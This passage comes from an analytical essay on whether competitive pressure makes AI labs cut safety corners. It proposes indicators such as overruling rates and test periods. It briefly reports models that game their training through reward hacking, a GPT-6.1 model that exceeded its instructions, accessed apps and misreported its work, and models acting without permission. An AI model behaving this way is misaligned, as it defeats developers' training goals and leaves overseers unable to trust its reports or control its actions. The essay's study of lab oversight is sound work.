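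Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to these partners when it released the model in September, five months later. It gave up sales to everyone else, though it recovered some of them from June by selling Fable, a line of models with cyber safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that the Trump administration then ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Fable, the first such order to an AI company. A lab that is short of computing power also loses fewer sales by restricting a release, since it could not have served every customer anyway. Reece attributes Anthropic's later price cuts to computing power it rents from SpaceXAI, so a shortage of computing power may have been part of its reasoning in April.

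OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for a much shorter time. It gave the model first to organizations in its Daybreak Access program and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It planned to keep the limits on its strongest cyber tools for longer.

### Earlier delays

Labs delayed models for safety reasons before 2026, but usually under less competitive pressure. OpenAI took nine months in 2019 to release the full version of GPT-2, a text generator it feared people would misuse, when such technology had almost no market. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude in March 2023, after judging that the gap between Claude and other public models had shrunk. In the meantime, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and become the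 best-known company in the field, so this may have been the most commercially damaging delay of all, though Anthropic could not have known that when it decided to wait.

In July 2025 Altman delayed a model that anyone could download, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. It was the second delay, and OpenAI had planned to launch the following week, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks late, along with test results from versions it had deliberately trained to be dangerous. The Financial Times had reported months earlier that the company was neglecting that kind of test.

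OpenAI trailed the leading Chinese labs in this part of the market. One of them, Moonshot, released a strong free model in the same week as Altman's announcement, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own. The three-week delay cost OpenAI little revenue because it earned its money from other products.

### Asking everyone to slow down

At the same time, the labs' leaders were also asking for help to slow the whole industry. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it, as did Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape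 the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials.

In September, Altman, Amodei and other industry leaders called more directly for slower development. President Trump rejected the idea that month, although his administration had already restricted Fable and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The administration was willing to slow down particular models but refused to slow down the whole industry, which a lab can't do alone.

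Critics think the calls serve the labs commercially. Gizmodo wrote that such calls let companies look like champions of safety without taking much initiative. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave. Both were preparing to sell shares, and a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. A shared limit on the pace of development would favor whichever lab was ahead when it began. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, who welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that companies might capture regulation for their own benefit.

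Several of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), which suggests they didn't think the warnings were good for business. A commercial motive wouldn't make the proposal wrong, but it would make the calls weak evidence of restraint. What labs gave up before anyone forced them to is better evidence.

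### Why did they stop?

One possibility is that stopping had become a habit, the kind of dominant response that could protect safety under threat. This explanation fits Anthropic's February rollback best. The company had been building tools to catch reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, a year earlier, when it noticed the problem only late in training. But the habit sometimes failed, because human reviewers dismissed the tools' warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

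Habit explains OpenAI's decisions less well. While preparing GPT-6 Astra, the company introduced an alignment test that could block internal use of a model, so its staff had only weeks of practice with the test when they assessed GPT-6.1. In August OpenAI did follow an existing rule that required safeguards during the development of a Critical-level model, but Pachocki said some of the new protections went beyond the company's framework. This improvisation also counts against the prediction that a threatened organization falls back on routine.

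In the 2013 race model, a comfortable lead makes a team more careful. This explains the GPT-6.1 and Mythos Preview cases better than the August pause, because OpenAI had not yet released Astra and did not say it had overtaken Anthropic until September. But OpenAI knew how capable Astra was before anyone else did, so it may have felt more secure than it looked.

GPT-6.1 was also a worse product in some ways. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Drivers notice bad brakes and stop buying the car, and businesses would likewise object to an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. This suggests that canceling the model was relatively easy. OpenAI still gave something up, because GPT-6.1 was expected to be a major improvement at working without human help, as Gangwar (2026) noted in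 *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

The limits on Astra's cyber tools and on Mythos Preview are stronger evidence of restraint because many customers would have paid for those hacking skills, and most victims of an attack would have had no connection to the lab.

Law and reputation are probably the main reasons labs slowed down over the summer. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July after the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. California can penalize a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice, such as Anthropic, must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before they put a model like Mythos on the European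 market, and can go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. As for reputation, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that without a pause, even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left.

Anthropic may have had ordinary engineering reasons for what it did in February and April. A model that learns to game its training learns less of what its developers want, so discarding three days of work may have been good business as well as good safety practice. Concern for reputation does not easily explain these decisions, because the company said nothing about the rollback or the freeze until August 31.

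These cases are a poor test of how labs respond to a rival. The August pauses followed the labs' own accidents, and the 1981 theory predicts looser control after such accidents. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 when it was ahead and may not have felt threatened. No lab is known to have delayed its best model for long while it was seriously behind and a rival endangered its main business.

### What labs don't announce

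Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, the day after it described its pauses. The Financial Times later reported that the company had skipped pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had caught Mythos 5 acting without permission a month earlier. Anthropic has not publicly explained why. The Next Web mentions a view that the company was aligning itself with the Trump administration, which would make the decision political rather than hurried.

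This difference distorts the record. Suppose safety staff at a lab ask for more time before ten launches, and the lab agrees twice. If it announces both delays and keeps quiet about the other eight requests, it looks to outsiders as if the lab delays whenever its safety staff are worried. Labs also leave some delays unannounced, as Anthropic did in the spring, so outsiders can't correct the count by assuming that every undisclosed decision was a refusal. The known cases show that labs sometimes slow down despite competition, but not how often.

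These cases give some idea of how much delay labs have been willing to accept. Once competition was intense, the training pauses lasted from days to weeks, and OpenAI replaced its canceled model within two months. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

On November 30, Amodei announced a pause on general releases of new advanced models. It could become a harder test of whether a lab will slow down despite competition, because Anthropic now has public shareholders and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that same month. If Anthropic keeps the pause while customers leave for OpenAI, the decision could not be attributed to a comfortable lead.

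## What could outsiders measure to see rigidity setting in?

To see whether pressure is making a lab rigid, outsiders would need figures for every launch, including the uneventful ones, starting well before any threat.

The eight proposed indicators below follow from the predictions about control, information and routine, and nobody has tried them on a lab. Six are new, and the other two quantify suggestions by Barkett and colleagues, who want companies to answer safety objections in writing and researchers to check whether changes in safety rules follow competitors' moves.

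| Indicator | How to calculate it | Public now? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent approvers | People or bodies outside research and product whose refusal would stop a release | Partly |
| Overruling rate | Safety objections overruled ÷ safety objections decided | No |
| Test period | Release date − date the lab fixed the version it released | Rarely |
| Outside access | Median number of days that outside evaluators had the model before release | Only the longest period, as a range |
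| System card delay | Date of the card − release date | Yes |
| Written answers | Objections answered in writing before release ÷ objections made | No |
| Reused tests | Tests carried over unchanged from the previous model ÷ all tests | Partly |
| Convenient rule changes | Changes in the 90 days before a release that the old rule would have blocked | Partly |

A change in one of this table's values matters if it follows a threat and is larger than both the lab's usual variation and the change at other labs. No value is good or bad in itself, because twenty days of testing may be plenty for a small update and far too few for a model with new abilities.

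### What labs already have to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't require a company to disclose how long anyone tested the model, who approved the release or who objected. A company can redact trade secrets, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small relative to the revenue of these larger developers.

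The EU asks for more information, but most of it goes to a regulator. Under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, a company reports on each model to the EU's AI Office. The report describes how the company decided to go ahead, whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, and what access and resources the testers had. It is due when the model goes on the market, but the company can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days if the office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company must also keep records of its key safety decisions and hand them over on request. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information.

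The AI Office could probably calculate several of the indicators for companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice, but a journalist or an academic could not. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that companies may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. It also gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission's enforcement powers begin, so the record is still short.

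Scorecards fill some of the gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The grades themselves are poor evidence of rigidity, because seven reviewers weight the indicators as they choose and the result combines how a company makes decisions with matters such as watermarks and military contracts. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but the drop doesn't show whether its executives had begun to consult fewer people.

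The companies' answers to the index's survey are more useful, because they include facts that appear nowhere else. But *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies did not take part until the December 2025 edition. A company could also stop answering just when its figures were getting worse. xAI replied in 2025 but is not among the five that replied in 2026.

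### Who can refuse, and who gets overruled

To count independent approvers, a researcher needs a rule for who is independent. One usable rule, from the European Commission's code, is that the executive who monitors how a company manages its risks should not also be in charge of research or product development. The main source for the count is the company's safety framework. At OpenAI, the board committee that can delay a launch would count, but the Safety Advisory Group would not, because the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants that power removed. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement, so an outsider could not complete the count there.

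If the number of people who must approve a launch falls from three to two, the company may only have merged two committees with nearly the same members. A lab could also keep the number high but weaken the review by appointing approvers who owe their jobs to the chief executive, or by sending them the file the night before the launch. It would help to know how often each approver has refused, but an approver who gets problems fixed early may never need to refuse.

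The overruling rate also needs a definition. An objection could be any written request from safety staff to delay, restrict or cancel a release, and executives overrule it if they go ahead without the requested change. The rate is misleading without the number of objections. Suppose safety staff make ten objections before one launch and executives overrule three, a rate of 30%. Before the next launch, staff make one objection and executives accept it. The rate falls to zero, perhaps only because most of the staff have given up objecting. A lab that wanted a low rate could also discourage people from putting concerns in writing, or classify their objections as suggestions.

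The rate can also rise for harmless reasons. If a lab asks more junior staff for their views, it will get more objections, and some of the new ones will be weak.

Only the labs have these records. California requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. But the channel is for evidence of catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, so a complaint that testers need another week would rarely qualify. Reports that reach the state are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, California's attorney general will publish anonymized, aggregated figures each year on the employee reports the office has reviewed. Outsiders may be able to tell from these figures that complaints are rising across the industry, but not which lab the complaints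 are about.

### Time, access and answers

The length of time a lab spends testing a model is hard to measure from outside because labs rarely publish the date on which they finished the model. Even the release date can be ambiguous. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, after a limited preview that the US government had requested. Counting to the public launch would overstate how long OpenAI had chosen to wait. Outsiders can't reliably infer the test period from written policies either. METR found that nine of twelve safety frameworks specified when or how often to test, but a lab can satisfy a rule to test before deployment with a few hours of testing.

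Careful labs can have short test periods. If testers find a flaw after 30 days and engineers retrain the model to fix it, the count restarts, and a release ten days later looks rushed. A lab should therefore report how many days before release it finished both the first version it seriously considered releasing and the version it released.

A lab could also cheat by declaring a model final and then continuing to change it. To prevent this, the lab could give an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of the model that day. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files, and any later change to them would produce a different code. The outside body would not need to see the model.

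For outside access, there are some published figures. In a data sheet from its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the longest continuous period that any outside evaluator had with a model before release:

| Company and model | Longest outside access |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks |

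It is better to compare a lab's numbers with its own past numbers than with those of other labs. xAI reported the longest access but did not name its evaluators, while OpenAI named nine outside groups. The institute's reviewers gave xAI a D- for risk assessment the following summer. The survey also covers only the longest period, so a lab could give one friendly evaluator six weeks and everyone else three days. The median would be harder to manipulate, especially if it covered only evaluators with access to a version without safety filters, who can learn more about what a model can do.

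Evaluators' access before a launch can fall for harmless reasons, such as already having working tests from the previous model. The measure will also become less informative as labs bring assessors on site, which OpenAI and Anthropic did in late 2026, because assessors who work there all year don't have a separate period of access before each launch.

It also matters whether evaluators can make their findings public. According to the 2025 data sheet, OpenAI's evaluators needed the company's approval to publish their pre-release work. The Chinese company Z.ai said its evaluators could publish without approval once the model was out.

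The delay between a model's launch and the publication of its system card was a good indicator until recently. California's law now requires the main risk results on launch day, so the delay should be zero for large developers. But a lab in a hurry could publish an incomplete card on time and add the awkward results later. A researcher could check for this by calculating the share of a model's published risk results that first appeared after launch, though some may be late for a good reason, such as a laboratory study that takes months. The lab would probably gain little by calling the release experimental, because the law covers any model that outsiders can use, unless the main purpose of that use is to develop or evaluate the model.

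Written answers to safety objections are the most promising way to tell a rigid lab from one that knowingly accepts risk. Barkett and colleagues propose that companies formally document each objection, answer it in writing and escalate it through people who are not responsible for the schedule. Suppose executives at two labs each overrule eight of ten objections, so that both labs have an overruling rate of 80%. If executives at the first lab answered all ten and discussed the evidence in each, they took in the information and chose to accept the risk. Executives at the second lab may have answered only two, in which case they may never have considered the rest.

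This indicator would be easy to game because a language model can quickly write polite replies. An outside reviewer would have to read a random sample and check whether the replies deal with the evidence. The share can also fall for harmless reasons, such as when members of a small team settle most disagreements by talking. No lab publishes these figures. The EU's code gives anonymous staff surveys as an example of one way to check whether employees are comfortable raising concerns, and a lab could easily publish the results.

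### Old tests and new rules

If a threatened lab falls back on routine, old tests should make up a larger share of the tests it runs. System cards name many of the tests, so an outsider can estimate this share by comparing two cards. The estimate will be rough because a lab may change a test's questions and keep its name. The AI Office is in a better position because it receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

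Reusing a test is often sensible, because researchers can't tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one unless they give both the same test. The European Commission's code allows companies to reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, though it also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. A lab can also lower its share of reused tests without learning much more about its model. If 40 of its 50 tests are old, adding 30 trivial new ones cuts the share from 80% to 50%.

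A narrower version, which would be harder to dilute, would count only the old tests on which the previous model already scored close to the maximum. A lab that relies on more and more of these tests is probably running them out of habit or for appearances.

Convenient rule changes are the hardest indicator to interpret, because a calculating lab would also remove a rule that stood in its way. They are grouped with the measures of routine because launching on schedule and following the safety framework are both habits, and they can conflict. If the lab repeatedly changes the framework so that it can launch, launching is probably the stronger habit. To judge whether pressure made it stronger, outsiders can check whether the changes became more common after a threat.

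Most of the information needed for this count is public. Large developers in California must publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so a lab could launch a model under a new rule before anyone outside has read it. The EU's code is stricter about timing, because a company must complete internal approval of its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The company must also log what changed in each update and why. The full framework goes to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

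A lab is sometimes right to drop an old rule. A threshold that seemed alarming in 2023 may turn out to have little connection with real danger, and the lab may discover this only when a model crosses it. To tell such a case from rigidity, a researcher can look at what the lab knew at the time and whether it replaced the rule with something equally demanding.

A lab can avoid the count by changing its rules long before it needs to, or by writing them so vaguely that they never block anything. The Future of Life Institute complains that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority, so the indicator will work worst on the labs with the vaguest rules.

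Barkett and colleagues suggest studying rule changes in bulk by classifying the direction of each revision and comparing its date with outside events. Thresholds should become more precise or stronger if labs are learning, while clauses about competitors should become more firmly established if labs are normalizing deviance. Hiding the dates from the people classifying the revisions would be a sensible precaution, since someone who knows that a rival launched the week before may read a neutral edit as a weakening of the rule.

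### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a rival launches a much better model, and one lab stands to lose many of its customers. Researchers compare how long that lab tested the last model it released before the launch with how long it tested the first one it released afterwards. They make the same comparison for four other labs that the launch did not seriously threaten, and average the results.

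| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened lab | 40 days | 22 days | −18 days |
| Comparison labs | 38 days | 33 days | −5 days |

If the threatened lab's testing time had changed by as much as the other labs' did, it would have tested for 35 days. It tested for 22, 13 fewer. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences.

The comparison removes the effect of anything that shortened testing at all the labs by about the same amount, such as better automated tests or a new law. It also removes lasting differences between the labs. If the threatened lab has always tested a little longer than the rest, that difference affects both of its figures equally and cancels out.

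The comparison does not rule out other causes that affected only the threatened lab. Its new model may have been a small update that needed less testing, or the lab may have bought a faster testing system that month. Its test periods may also have been getting shorter already. If the last three were 58, 49 and 40 days, the lab had been cutting nine days per model before the rival did anything, and the same trend would have led to 31 days for the next model. Researchers therefore need data from several launches before the threat to check for such a trend.

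Choosing the comparison labs is also difficult. All the frontier labs sell to similar customers, so the rival's launch may have threatened the comparison labs a little too. In that case, some of their five-day fall is an effect of the threat, and 13 days is an underestimate. The rival is a bad comparison because a lab that has just taken the lead may relax.

Chance is the biggest problem with so few labs. Researchers can check for it by repeating the calculation as if each comparison lab had been the threatened one. But with five labs in total, the threatened lab would have a one in five chance of showing the largest fall even if the threat had no effect, so one episode is weak evidence however large the fall is. If researchers studied three threats and the threatened lab showed the largest fall each time, the chance of that happening without any effect would be 1 in 125, provided the episodes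 were independent. Researchers would have to decide in advance which launches count as threats and which labs to compare, because otherwise they could pick cases that show the effect.

Today's scorecard data would not show the effect. If the labs reported these test periods in the ranges that the Future of Life Institute used for outside access, the threatened lab would go from "more than 5 weeks" to "more than 3 weeks, up to 5". The average comparison lab, which went from 38 days to 33, would move between the same two ranges. Collecting exact dates would take the labs no extra work.

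The threatened lab's 22 calendar days would also have fallen short of the guideline in the EU's code, which suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of serious risks. Twenty-two calendar days contain at most 16 business days, while 33 contain at least 23. The guideline is not a fixed minimum, and some of the preparation can happen before the model is ready.

Even a perfectly measured 13-day fall in testing time would not establish threat rigidity, because a calculating lab might also cut its testing. The other indicators could help distinguish the two. If the share of reused tests at the threatened lab rose from 60% to 85% while the share of objections answered in writing fell from 90% to 40%, that would fit rigidity. If the lab had instead kept its new tests and answered every objection, calculation would be the better explanation.

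### What a lab could do when the indicators worsen

Pilots have faced a version of this problem. On December 28, 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The captain had all the information he needed in the cockpit, but his attention was on the landing gear. Federal investigators blamed him for failing to monitor the fuel and respond to what the crew told him about it. They also found that the other two flight crew members had either not grasped how serious the situation was or not managed to get their concern across.

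The accident helped persuade airlines to adopt crew resource management, the training that Plotnick and colleagues recommend for countering threat rigidity. Junior crew members practice stating concerns plainly and proposing solutions, and captains practice asking for objections. The summary of Plotnick and colleagues' paper gives no estimate of how much the training helps.

Some of the best numbers come from surgery, where teams borrowed the method. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams in this way with 34 that had not yet done so. The death rate after surgery fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others. This comparison has a similar weakness to the one with the invented labs, because nobody assigned the hospitals to the two groups at random.

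Copying the paperwork of a safety practice may not be enough to get its benefits. Ontario's hospitals introduced surgical safety checklists around 2010 and reported using them for nearly every operation. A 2014 study of 101 of these hospitals by David Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths. A lab that responds to worsening indicators by adding a "dissent considered" box to its launch form should expect a similarly disappointing result.

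If written answers or objections become rare, a lab could train testers and executives together, as airlines do with crews. It could also hold practice launch reviews, much as pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, with one serious test result hidden in the file, and record whether anyone finds it, reports it and gets the launch stopped. A lab that stopped three of ten practice launches in the spring and eight of ten in the autumn would have some evidence that the training was working, though staff may behave differently when the launch is real.

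High-reliability organizations offer a different model of control. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described how US Navy aircraft carriers handle flights at sea. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first, and isn't punished for being wrong. The rules therefore move some authority down at the most dangerous moments, which is the opposite of what threat rigidity predicts about control.

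A lab could let any safety tester stop a launch for 48 hours, after which someone more senior would have to decide. This would be more disruptive than a pause on an aircraft carrier, which may last only minutes, and staff might stop launches too often. But 48 hours is short compared with the delays labs have already accepted, and the number of stops would be useful to track. If the stops suddenly cease after a rival's launch, the lab's leaders should find out why.

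To address shrinking test periods, Barkett and colleagues recommend that labs release models in stages and require positive evidence of safety at each stage before starting the next. Different people would have the authority to halt a release and to ship it. Requiring evidence of safety reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced. If a lab ran out of time, it would lack the evidence to continue, so the launch would wait without anyone having to win an argument for delay.

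They also recommend the pre-mortem, in which staff imagine before a release that it has ended in disaster and work out which decisions led to it. This suits a lab that has begun to reuse too many tests, because each imagined disaster can suggest a test the lab doesn't yet have. Bringing in outsiders, as some of the newspapers in Gilbert's study did, could make the list of disasters less predictable.

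If staff seem afraid to object, a better meeting won't help much. Barkett and colleagues point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots and others report mistakes and near misses without blame. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report to the agency that could suspend their licenses. California's internal channel is also anonymous, but each lab runs its own, and an employee at a small company may doubt that anonymity will protect them. An independent body that collected reports from every lab could offer better protection and notice when several labs had the same near miss.

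All this may not transfer easily to AI labs. Researchers chose to study carriers for their good safety records, so less successful organizations may have had the same practices without anyone writing about them. A carrier also has no competitor that gains customers while the deck is closed. Pilots who ignore a warning may die in the crash, so they have a personal reason to listen that lab executives mostly lack. The training can help people hear one another when they want to avoid the same accident, but it probably won't change the mind of an executive who has heard the warning and prefers to launch.

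These practices work by becoming habits, and a lab can't build a habit in the week after a rival's launch. If it waits until then, it will probably add new forms and approvals in a hurry, which the 1981 theory counts as a symptom of rigidity. In that week it can still move the launch date, answer the objections already on file and give the outside testers back the days they have lost.
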